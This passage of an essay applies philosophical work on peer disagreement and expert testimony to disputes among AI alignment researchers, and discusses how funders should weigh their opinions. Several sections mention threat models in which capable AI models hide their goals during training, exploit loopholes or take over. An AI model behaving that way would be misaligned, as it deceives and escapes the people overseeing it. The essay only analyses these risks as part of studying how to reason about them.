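Christensen accepts it and explains why it is not a problem. Conciliationism is a rule about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. The pair at 80% have responded properly to each other, but the original evidence still counts against them and gives them the same reason as before to come down to 30%. The peer who moved from 20% to 50%, on the other hand, made no mistake at any stage. She took account of evidence that happened to be misleading.

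Christensen explains how two people with the same evidence can differ in this way by imagining a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50% chance that you have taken it, you should doubt your answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander working on the same problem has no reason to doubt theirs. Information about your reliability matters to you in a way that it doesn't matter to others. Similarly, you can use a colleague's opinion to check your reasoning, but you can't use your own opinion to check itself. When one of two peers has misread the evidence, the evidence and the other's dissent both count against that peer's view, whereas the evidence supports the view of the peer who read it correctly and only the dissent counts against it.

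Christensen seems right that Kelly's example shows equal weight is not a complete account of rational belief, but doesn't show that a careful person should move less than halfway. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* supports the same conclusion from Kelly's own premise that what you should believe depends on all your evidence. It argues that this is why someone who judged the evidence correctly should give a peer equal weight. It defends equal weight only tentatively for those who misjudged the evidence.

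### The total evidence view

Kelly later argued for the total evidence view, on which what you should believe depends on both the first-order evidence, such as experiments and arguments, and the higher-order evidence that other people's opinions provide about how well you have judged it.

Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to four colleagues separately, and each examines it and declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. The first colleague's verdict should already lower her confidence somewhat. If she could ignore it, she would meet the second colleague as confident as before, could ignore that verdict too, and so on. Kelly therefore gave up the idea that someone who reasoned well can disregard dissent. He still thinks a genuine proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's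 mistake can't cancel it.

The relative weight of the two kinds of evidence varies from case to case. A single dissenter counts for little against a proof, while a very large number of peers who reached their views independently can outweigh almost any argument. Kelly also denies that two opposed opinions cancel out, because together they increase the share of the evidence that favours agnosticism. If the other evidence strongly supports a claim and two peers disagree about it symmetrically, the reasonable credence is above 50% but lower than it would be without their opinions.

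Threat models are much less conclusive than proofs, because most of the evidence about them comes from systems much weaker than the ones people are worried about. A mathematician whose colleagues reject her proof could run it through a computer proof checker, but alignment researchers have nothing comparable. So on Kelly's later view, the researcher at 95% has to give her colleague's dissent considerably more weight than the mathematician gives any one colleague's.

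### Extra weight for one's own judgment

Other philosophers think you may favour your own judgment because it is yours, whether or not you reasoned better. In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) argues that it is rational to have a basic trust in your own intuitions that you need not extend to other people's. His reason is that your own intuitions can guide your thinking directly, while other people's can do so only through your beliefs about them. If the researcher and her colleague each give their own judgment twice the weight of the other's, she moves from 95% to 67%, he moves from 10% to 38%, and both may be perfectly reasonable.

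In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen grants that our own intuitions guide us differently than other people's do, but doesn't see why this should make anyone less conciliatory. We often completely trust things we can access only indirectly, such as the reading on someone else's thermometer.

In *Not just a truthometer*, David Enoch argues that you can't treat yourself as just one truth-detecting instrument, or "truthometer", among many. To judge how reliable your colleague is, you have to compare what he has said with what is true, and you can only rely on your own beliefs about what is true. Each disagreement therefore counts slightly against him. Critics reply that this misleads you about his reliability, because you may be the one who is mistaken.

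Elga's bootstrapping argument applies here, because the researcher and her colleague could each use the same thirty disagreements to conclude that they are the better judge. Kelly agrees with Elga that this is absurd, so he rejects giving one's own view extra weight. He thinks his own position avoids the problem because it has no general rule that you should favour yourself. In some disagreements, the evidence will make it reasonable to think that you made the mistake.

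Kelly offers another way for both sides to keep their views. He thinks a body of evidence often permits a range of credences. If your credence is 70%, a peer's is slightly lower, and both are within the range, neither of you has to change. A conciliator who denies this has to accept the uniqueness thesis, which holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a claim. Many philosophers find that implausible, but rejecting it doesn't help the researcher much. If the evidence permitted everything from 10% to 95%, she could learn very little from it about the danger, and she would struggle to explain why she is so confident.

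### Intuitions that resist being written down

The researcher may say that her colleague has not seen all her evidence. After ten years she has a feel for which safety plans will fail, and she can't fully put it into words.

Peter van Inwagen is the best-known philosopher to have considered such a defence. *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, recounts his disagreement with David Lewis about free will. Van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, but Lewis, whose ability he considered formidable, knew the arguments and disagreed. Van Inwagen asked how he could go on believing it. His best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he didn't know how to communicate.

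A person can have evidence that she can't yet put into words. A chess master often sees that a move is bad before she can say why, and we trust her because she has played thousands of games and found out who won. By Kelly's litmus test, an intuition is evidence only if it reliably indicates the truth. An alignment researcher may have had plenty of feedback on whether a training run would fail or a model would exploit a loophole, but she has had none on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

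Her colleague can say the same thing. He has spent ten years training models and has a feel for how readily they take correction. Kelly discusses a parallel case. Two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from the finishing line, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. Each has some evidence that the other lacked, namely how the finish looked to them. Once they compare notes, the total evidence favours neither horse, and Kelly agrees with the equal weight view that both should suspend judgment. If the two researchers really do have private intuitions of similar quality, then even on Kelly's view they should move close to the midpoint between their opinions. So appealing to private evidence helps the researcher only if she has some reason to think her intuition is better than his. If she does, he was only an apparent peer, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*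 points out.

A researcher who disagrees with a colleague has one kind of private information that he can't match, because she knows she is sober and sincere. Christensen uses this to explain a variant of the restaurant bill case in which you work out your share on paper, check it several times with a calculator and get $43 every time. Your friend appears to have been just as careful but says the share is $45. You can stay about as confident as you were, because two honest and careful people would almost never disagree after so much checking, and you can rule out joking or drunkenness more easily in your own case than in hers. This reasoning doesn't apply to alignment, where honest mistakes are common and explain a disagreement far better than a joke would.

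The researcher could let her colleague test her intuition by having them both predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. If she did much better over fifty predictions, he would have a reason to trust her feel for how models behave, even if he didn't share it. He would still need further reason to trust it about catastrophe.

### What neither of them can tell from the inside

The table shows the opinion the researcher should reach under each view, depending on what the evidence supports. Kelly gives no formula for the total evidence view, so its figures assume, for illustration, that the evidence counts as much as the average of the two opinions. Under the extra weight view, her own judgment again counts twice.

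| View | Evidence supports 95% | Evidence supports 40% | Evidence supports 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, by averaging | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Extra weight | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Total evidence | 74% | 46% | 31% |
| Right reasons | 95% | 40% | 10% |

Christensen would add that in the second and third columns she also has a reason to correct her reading of the evidence, whatever her colleague thinks. To use either of the last two rows, she has to know which column she is in, which is what she and her colleague disagree about. She believes the evidence supports 95%, so she will read the right-reasons view as permission to stay there, while her colleague will read it as permission to stay at 10%. At least one of them is misapplying the view and has no way of noticing.

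Kelly sees this difficulty. He imagines a student who at first regards a classmate as a peer but decides, after a term of arguments, that the classmate's replies are too weak for him to count as one. Kelly thinks her conclusion can be reasonable if the replies really are weak, and unreasonable if she is too dogmatic to see their merits. He concedes that the two cases might seem the same to her, but he thinks her conclusion is still more reasonable in the first, since bad reasoning often feels exactly like good reasoning.

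That is a fair point about what makes a belief rational, but it doesn't help someone decide what to believe. Telling a funder to back the agenda that will work is unhelpful in the same way, because the funder doesn't know which agenda that is.

A simple calculation shows how much the researcher risks by relying on her own reading. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of either 95% or 10%, and the error of any other credence is the square of its distance from the correct one. If she stays at 95%, her error is zero if she is right and about 0.72 if he is. If she moves to 52.5%, her error is 0.18 in either case. Staying gives a lower average error than moving halfway only if she has more than a 75% chance of being right. Even with an 80% chance, her best credence would be 78%. Kelly could object that she shouldn't ignore the evidence when she estimates this chance. But if she bases the estimate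 on her own reading of the evidence, she will get a high figure whether or not that reading is correct.

The equal weight view also requires her to judge whether her colleague is a peer, and she might get that wrong. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, observes that Elga's formula alone would allow someone never to change her view, as long as she had always expected to be right in such disagreements. A stubborn researcher could therefore stay at 95% under either view, but Elga requires her to have grounds for that expectation that are independent of the disputed argument, and other people can examine those grounds.

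### Who has a view to keep

Kelly's early defence of steadfastness is explicitly about someone "within the dispute". A neutral onlooker who knew only that two equally qualified judges disagreed would have no reason to favour either. Kelly argues that the judges themselves know more, because they have looked at the evidence.

Christensen argues that a participant in a disagreement and an onlooker should draw different conclusions even when both have examined the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence in a claim. An onlooker reads it correctly on her own, then learns that one researcher is also at 95% and another is at 10%. Averaging all three opinions gives her 67%. The researcher at 95% has only her colleague's opinion to average with her own, so equal weight takes her to 52.5%. The onlooker can use that researcher's opinion to check her own reading of the evidence, but the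 researcher can't use it to check herself.

A grantmaker who has studied the threat models and reached her own view is a party to the dispute, even if she has never published on it. She can consider how strong the evidence is and how confident she is in her reading of it, and her conclusion may be some distance from the experts' average. Whether to keep funding or pursuing a line of research is a separate decision, since people can continue for the sake of inquiry even as they revise their credence.

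The case for keeping one's own view doesn't apply to a newcomer or donor who hasn't worked one out. Kelly himself says that if all you know about a question is how opinion on it is distributed, that distribution determines what you should believe. He and Elga agree that someone who knows only that two equally qualified researchers assign a claim probabilities of 95% and 10% should be around the middle.

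If the newcomer adopts her supervisor's view, she still has no view of her own. Kelly points out that when a student believes something because her teacher does, her belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. If the newcomer reads the arguments herself and becomes 95% confident after a few months, she does have her own view. But the right-reasons view justifies keeping a view only for people who have scrutinised the evidence thoroughly, and Kelly recommends some deference to anyone who knows the evidence better.

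A grantmaker who read the evidence correctly may be justified in holding a credence far above the average, but a donor who can't check her reading doesn't share that justification. The donor sees only another qualified person with a firm opinion, and the researcher at 10% is just as firm. A donor who gives the grantmaker money to allocate is betting on her judgment and needs some reason to trust it besides her confidence.

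## How to judge who is a peer or an expert on alignment

Under Elga's rule, how far you should move towards an adviser's view depends on how likely you think she is to be right. Elga gives no substantive account of how to judge this for a particular adviser, a question he considers as broad as asking when evidence supports a hypothesis. Funders and newcomers in alignment still have to judge it, for researchers who often rate one another very differently.

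### Equal ability or an equal chance of being right

Kelly defines peers as people with equal evidence and ability, while Elga defines them as people with an equal chance of being right. Two people can meet one definition but not the other. Matheson, in *Disagreement*, borrows an example from Christensen in which two people have each run a poll on the same question, with samples of the same size and quality. They have different evidence but are equally likely to be right. Two people can also have the same evidence and abilities but not be equally likely to be right, if one starts from a mistaken assumption about the subject.

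Outside simple cases, two people almost never have exactly equal evidence and ability. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, imagines two philosophers, Mike and Keith, who specialise in the same problem, trained at similar schools and have often discussed their views. Each still knows some arguments that the other doesn't. To be sure they shared every argument, they would have to read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences and log the hours they spent thinking, which few people do. If intuitions count as evidence, even this wouldn't be enough. In alignment, a researcher at an AI company may have seen training runs that nobody outside it knows about, while an independent theorist may remember a decade of forum arguments that the company researcher never read.

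Equal ability is just as hard to establish. It can depend on logical skill, care, honesty, practical skills such as reading instruments, and background beliefs about which sources to trust. One person's advantage in logic might offset another's in the laboratory, but it would be hard to tell. King thinks the most straightforward way to find out is to look at track records, which are often hard to come by. Matheson thinks he has never met anyone else who is his epistemic peer.

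Relaxing the standard so that rough equals count as peers creates another problem. King imagines two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who have the same evidence in a murder case, except that only Holmes has the piece that establishes the defendant's guilt. They are rough equals, but Holmes has no reason to move towards Mason's view that the defendant is innocent.

Someone who concludes that she has no peers still can't ignore dissent. Matheson describes two good thermometers in one room, one slightly more reliable than the other. If the better one shows 80 degrees and the other shows 74, you should be less confident of 80 than before you saw the second reading. A newcomer who expects to be right in 60% of her disagreements with a colleague might weight their estimates 60 to 40. If she gives a claim 80% and he gives it 10%, she moves to 52%, only seven points above the 45% she would reach by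 counting him as an equal. King adds that people often can't tell who is better placed to judge. He finds it plausible that a belief is not rational if you know someone disputes it and have no reason to think you are better placed than they are.

Elga's definition is more practical for a funder, because only differences that affect the answer matter. Matheson points out that a physicist knows far more than a ten-year-old but may be no more likely to know where the nearest Starbucks is. Equally able researchers may also reason in different styles, one from formal arguments and another from experiments. This difference matters only if one style works better on the question, but alignment researchers disagree partly about which style does.

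### Ann and Beth

Elga uses his definition to explain why equal weight doesn't require people to suspend judgment on everything controversial. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, as Elga's rule requires, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on that question, however clever and well informed Beth is.

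If a friend disagrees with you about an arithmetic problem, such as 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge her reliability by her training and past record without relying on any disputed answer. But Ann has no such separate basis for judging Beth's reliability on abortion. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough on the connected questions, Elga's rule even requires Ann to become more confident when Beth disagrees.

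One objection is that people who follow the rule would listen only to those who already agree with them. Elga replies that they should still consider opposing arguments with an open mind, since his rule covers only how much weight to give the mere fact that someone disagrees. He also points out that people don't agree with their own group about everything. Someone who differs from Ann only a little on the connected questions may be almost her peer, and Ann would then have to revise her view a good deal.

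A harder objection is that Ann shouldn't take her views on souls and rights for granted, because Beth disputes those too. The objection says Ann should treat all these disputes as one large disagreement and ask how reliable Beth is about all of it. Elga replies that this question has no definite answer, because once Ann sets aside so much of her moral and political outlook, she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. She may still think Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her view about whether those talents make someone a good judge of ethics is part of the outlook she has set aside.

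### Ann and Beth as alignment researchers

Suppose Maya and Leo are equally experienced alignment researchers. Maya thinks that today's training methods would lead to catastrophe if developers applied them to much stronger systems, and Leo thinks they wouldn't. They also disagree about three connected questions. Maya expects capable models to hide their goals during training, while Leo thinks this is unlikely. She doubts that good behaviour in training will carry over to unfamiliar situations, and he expects that it mostly will. She expects AI to shoot past human ability in a sudden jump. He expects something like the path Rohin Shah described in one of the interviews that AI Impacts conducted with researchers, in which systems are twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. (Shah said he would be "pretty worried" if someone went straight from twice to 10,000 times.)

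Maya thinks Leo is wrong about everything that bears on the catastrophe question. She doesn't count him as a peer, so Elga's rule allows her to stay close to her original view. Leo can reason the same way about her.

Maya can also use this reasoning to dismiss Leo on all four questions. When they argue about deception, she cites his mistakes about generalisation, speed and catastrophe, and when they argue about generalisation, she cites his mistakes about the other three. She never uses her answer to a question to defend that same answer, so each time she seems to satisfy the independence principle. But each of her four answers depends on the other three, and Leo disputes them all. If everyone reasoned like this, each camp would recognise only people who agree with it as peers or experts.

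Elga's reply about Ann helps Maya less, because she can set aside all four questions and still know a lot about Leo. She knows whether other people can replicate his experiments, whether he finds the errors in his colleagues' papers and how well he predicts what current models will do. Elga says that when two people share this much common ground, they may well be peers or near-peers about the rest. The equal weight view then requires each to give the other's opinion significant weight, so Maya should probably move much further towards Leo than Ann moves towards Beth.

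Other disagreements about AI are closer to Ann and Beth's. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They add that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Martin (2020), in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, argues that you can assess an opponent's ability to know something only where the conditions for knowing it are not open to debate. Alignment researchers debate those conditions when they disagree about how much experiments on weak systems reveal about strong ones. If Martin is right, Maya can't show that Leo is her equal or that he is a worse judge than she is.

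People may also be bad at rating their opponents. Betts (2023) argues in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* that good judges of peerhood are hard to find. In the AI Impacts interviews, Shah and the researcher Adam Gleave both said they understood other people's views much less well than they would like. Christiano said that even people who had tried hard to understand MIRI's intuitions mostly ended up understanding one side or the other. If Maya rates Leo lower for his view on deception without knowing his reasons for it, she is relying entirely on her own view.

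A funder can look for researchers who agree with each camp on some questions. Someone who agrees with Maya about deception and with Leo about speed is harder for either of them to dismiss. Christiano is a real example, since his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky began with a long list of agreements.

### What an outsider can learn from the arguments

A funder or newcomer with no settled view on deception or generalisation can't rate researchers by their answers to those questions. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice in this position can choose between two rival experts. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

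Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" if a novice can't check it and "exoteric" if she can. Most funders can't check a claim about what a network's internal states represent, but they may be able to check whether a company released a model before finishing its safety tests. Much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, and a novice also can't easily tell whether the esoteric claims support the conclusion. So she can seldom accept the conclusion on the strength of the argument itself.

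A novice who can't judge the experts' rebuttals may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every point and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably take this as a sign that the first knows more. Quick and fluent answers are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

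In alignment, a researcher's silence is also weak evidence that they have no answer to a critic. The economist Robin Hanson, an early critic of Yudkowsky, told AI Impacts that he had written about the subject for years and received very little engagement. He said Yudkowsky and others debated him early on but stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition, except to respond to passing remarks by high-status people. Whether or not that is fair, an argument can go unanswered because nobody thought the critic was worth the time. A funder will learn more from an exchange in which both sides agreed to keep replying until they had dealt with the main points.

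*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about Goldman's project. It accepts that novices are unlikely to settle an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that rating the experts will reliably give them a better-justified judgment. The funder is in a somewhat better position than Goldman's novice because she can follow many of the arguments and has months to ask questions.

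### Credentials, and skill at what

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. A doctorate in machine learning shows that examiners thought the candidate had mastered the field's methods and accepted facts, which is useful evidence in a dispute about whether an experiment was sound. But there are no accepted facts about how superintelligent systems behave, so no examiner can test a candidate's knowledge of them. Severin Field also surveyed AI experts and found that expertise in AI doesn't guarantee familiarity with the safety debate.

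A profession can also give credentials to many people who have little expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health professionals and considers it devastating. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. Mizrahi's claim seems too sweeping for questions such as how to train a network, where researchers find out within days whether they were right. It is a more serious worry for predictions of catastrophe, because researchers get no such feedback on them.

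The AI Impacts interviews show how far the debate extends beyond technical expertise. AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Christiano, Shah, Gleave, Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Shah still saw about a 10% chance that AI would not be safe without extra intervention. Most of the five were technical researchers, but Asya Bergal, who wrote up the results, noticed that many of their reasons for optimism were not particularly technical.

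Shah's main reason was that developers will probably fix problems as they appear, instead of patching a faulty system and releasing it again. Gleave expected gradual progress because advances in AI come from many small tricks and a lot of computing power. Hanson looked at innovation in general, using evidence such as academic citations and the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800, and concluded that most progress comes in small steps. Christiano argued that researchers often get nowhere with a problem at first and then solve it within about ten years. Bergal thought economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge some of these claims.

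A funder who wants expert opinion on a threat model could therefore break it into separate claims and ask different people about each.

| Claim | People with relevant skills | What past results could show |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models will hide their goals during training | Machine-learning researchers | Whether they predict the behaviour of current models |
| Good behaviour will carry over to unfamiliar situations | Machine-learning researchers | Whether fixes that work on one test also work on others |
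| Capabilities will grow gradually | Forecasters, economists and historians of technology | Whether they predicted the pace of recent progress |
| Developers will repair unsafe systems before releasing them | Sociologists and specialists in industrial safety | What companies did after earlier failures |

Nobody is likely to be the best judge of all four. An excellent interpretability researcher may be no better than a well-read funder at predicting whether a company will delay a profitable product. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% mainly because she trusts companies to behave well, her technical skill is a poor reason to defer to her estimate.

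### Interests

Goldman advises trusting an expert who has no reason to mislead more than one who does. He cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted a result, because companies may have sponsored analyses mainly of drugs they already expected to do well.

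Researchers at AI companies have an obvious interest in believing that alignment is going well. Their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on products that regulators might restrict if they thought alignment was failing. But organisations that campaign against AI development have an interest in believing that the danger is great, because that belief is why their donors give. Many researchers outside the companies depend on a single large funder, which gives them a reason not to argue that its favourite agenda is worthless.

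Statements against a person's interest deserve extra weight, but they can be hard to identify. Christiano gave a 10% chance of AI takeover within a year while he sat on OpenAI's board, although the estimate was bad publicity for the company. Hubinger argues that alignment remains unsolved although he works at Anthropic, but his job there is to look for alignment failures, and that job matters more if alignment is hard. Garriga-Alonso had less to gain from saying that further speculative work was pointless, since he left a safety job over that view.

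Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic but disagree about how solvable the problem looks, so a researcher's employer is a poor guide to their overall view of alignment. The employer matters more for particular claims, such as an employee's assurance that the company's latest model is safe. A funder should look for an outside check on those claims.

Whole fields can have interests too. Goldman warns that a research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to attract money, or miss some evidence because it excludes certain viewpoints. In either case, asking a second member of the field won't help.

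### Why a hundred opinions may be worth three

Consulting more experts does not always make up for the unreliability of each one. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him is no further evidence that he is right. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

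Goldman demonstrates the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that expert X believes it. To update on this, you multiply your odds on H by the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, also believes H, you multiply again by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

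Y's agreement with X adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so his agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose a newcomer gives a threat model a 50% chance of being true, and X is three times as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X accepts it raises her estimate to 75%. If a second, equally reliable and independent expert also accepts it, her estimate rises to 90%. If the second person is instead a former student of X, who would agree with him 90% of the time if he was right and 60% if he was wrong, the student's agreement raises her estimate to 82%.

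For numerical estimates, statisticians often express the same idea as an effective number of opinions. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors have the same variance, s², and the average correlation between two people's errors is r. The variance of their average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

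effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 opinions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Number of opinions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding judges raises the effective number of independent judges toward 1/r, where r is the correlation between their judgments, but never above it. At a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth fewer than four independent judges of the same quality. So a funder who has already spoken to ten people from one research community will gain little from speaking to ten more of its members, and should look for someone who came to the subject another way.

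The correlation that matters is between people's errors. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are right, so their agreement doesn't make any of them redundant. Nobody can measure the correlation between alignment researchers' errors about catastrophe, because nobody yet knows the right answer, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlation is clearly above zero, though, because many of these researchers read the same essays, learned from the same teachers and use the same forums. Sceptics' errors can be correlated too, if many of them dismiss the danger because one famous computer scientist did.

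According to Goldman, the philosopher John Pollock suggested that we should assume experts are independent unless we have evidence otherwise, and count how many take each side. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field so often share influences. He also points out that the smaller side in a dispute may carry more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent, so creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

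Matheson, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, cites a 2013 paper in which Jennifer Lackey argues that a further opinion can still carry weight when it depends on someone else's. Someone who learned a view from another person may have checked how reliable that person is and stayed alert to reasons for doubt, and would have dropped the view if she had found any. Goldman agrees that a person who hears X's reasons, looks for objections that X missed and ends up agreeing adds some evidence. X's former student in the example above does this, and his agreement changes the log of the odds a little over a third as much as an independent expert's would.

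Lackey's point is a good reason not to dismiss every researcher who first learned about alignment from Yudkowsky's essays. Under the formula, too, a second opinion always adds something unless the correlation is 1. But the additions shrink quickly, and a funder can only credit researchers with checking what they were taught if there is some sign of it, such as publicly rejecting something their teachers believe.

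### Who joins the field

People's views about the danger affect whether they become alignment researchers. Suppose 1,000 able people read the arguments. A hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, 200 put it at 10% and 700 put it at 1%, so the average is about 8%. If half of the first group join the field, along with one in ten of the second and one in a hundred of the third, there will be 77 researchers with an average estimate of 35%. All of them may be honest and clever, and they may have reached their views independently, but a survey of the field would still give a figure more than four times as high as a survey of all 1,000.

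Polling more researchers does not remove this bias. Selection can also work in the other direction. People who think building powerful AI is indefensible seldom apply to AI companies, so safety teams there may be more hopeful than the field as a whole. People who decide alignment is hopeless, or already solved, may leave research.

Using the 8% figure to correct for this would be a mistake, because people who stayed out of the field have usually spent less time on the question, and some who joined may have done so because they understood the arguments better. A funder could instead look for people who studied the arguments carefully for some reason other than worry about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did something like this by recruiting forecasters with strong records on other subjects. Former alignment researchers are also useful, since they know the arguments and no longer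 depend on the field for a living.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Claims that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Novices can't judge it now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will see whether it was right. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that she knows something they don't, even if they never understand her methods.

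Funders can't judge researchers by their predictions about catastrophe, because by the time everyone could check those predictions, it would be too late to use the result. Funders have to rely on track records on related questions, and the best documented of these is the pace of AI progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd's own March 2025 figures for where existing trends would take capabilities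 by the end of 2026 proved too low.

The results for 2025 alone are less one-sided. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, but the best system scored 72.6%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low. So a group can look well calibrated for one benchmark and year and badly wrong for another.

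A funder can sometimes spot overconfidence before the results are in. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how AI would perform in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them. He found similar overconfidence on every question.

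Success at predicting AI capabilities is only partial evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI takeover this century at 1%, because she sees a 5% chance that AI will become powerful enough to take over and a 20% chance that it would do so if it could. If progress persuades her to raise the first figure to 50%, her estimate rises to 10%, although she has learned nothing about alignment. Funders should similarly raise the estimates of superforecasters who thought AI risk was low because they expected slow progress. They have no similar reason to adjust the estimates of those who expected rapid progress and thought developers would keep control.

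Company leaders had the best record in Todd's comparison, but that isn't a good reason to trust them about safety. They see models before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which helps them predict capabilities but helps much less in predicting whether anyone can control those models. Their record also provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests. When AI progresses faster than expected, it tends to beat forecasts on many benchmarks at once, so the forecasters' errors are correlated. By the same formula as before, 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Someone who always predicts faster progress than everyone else would have done very well in this period without any insight.

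Predictions about alignment itself would be more relevant. Researchers could forecast whether a model that has stopped misbehaving on one test will also behave well on another, or whether an interpretability team will find a goal that someone has hidden in a model. After models grew much larger without becoming misaligned from training on prediction alone, Hubinger lowered his estimate of that danger. A researcher who had forecast both the growth and the absence of this misalignment would deserve more of a funder's attention than one who had forecast only the growth. But neither would have shown that they could predict what happens once models are too capable for people to check.

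## Why the disagreement persists, and what that shows

Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem implies that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano have knowingly disagreed about alignment for more than a decade, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail for them. Which one fails matters to outsiders. A funder can wait for more evidence if that is all the two sides lack, but she should doubt anyone who is confident if the field's ways of reasoning don't lead to the truth.

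### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires that two people share priors, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors, the credences they hold after each has learned something privately. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also lists common knowledge of each person's rationality as a condition.

The proof is short. Call the claim E, and let M be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. M leaves open several possibilities for what the first person privately learned. Her posterior for E must be the same number, q₁, in all of them, because otherwise M wouldn't settle what it is. Her credence in E given M alone is an average over those possibilities, and an average of equal numbers is that same number:

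P(E given M) = q₁

By the same reasoning, the second person's posterior gives P(E given M) = q₂. They share the prior P, so q₁ = q₂.

Suppose two researchers both start at 50% on a threat model, and each runs a private experiment. A worrying result is three times as likely if the threat model is true, and a reassuring one is three times as likely if it is false. One gets a worrying result and goes to 75%, while the other gets a reassuring one and goes to 25%. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 50%. If both had seen worrying results, they would each have announced 75% and then risen to 90%. They don't need to discuss the experiments, because each trusts the other's number.

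Alignment researchers don't trust one another to reason ideally. Soares, for example, was 85% confident in the alignment difficulty he described, but Karnofsky wrote in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* that he didn't trust Soares "to have thought about this as well as he thinks he has." Karnofsky also believed that several machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he called this a huge judgment call.

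Without that trust, Karnofsky needed Soares's reasons, and Soares couldn't easily explain them. Soares said his confidence came from playing a kind of game against himself. One player describes how a trained AI would do something dangerous after release. The second describes a situation in the training data where developers would already have corrected that behaviour. The first player then looks for a subtler failure, and so on. Soares's side wins if the second player has to assume exotic training data. Karnofsky's side wins if the failures depend on the AI having learned unnatural concepts, or come so late that the AI could do its vital work first. Each expected his own side to win, and Soares admitted that it was hard to agree on which player's assumptions were less plausible.

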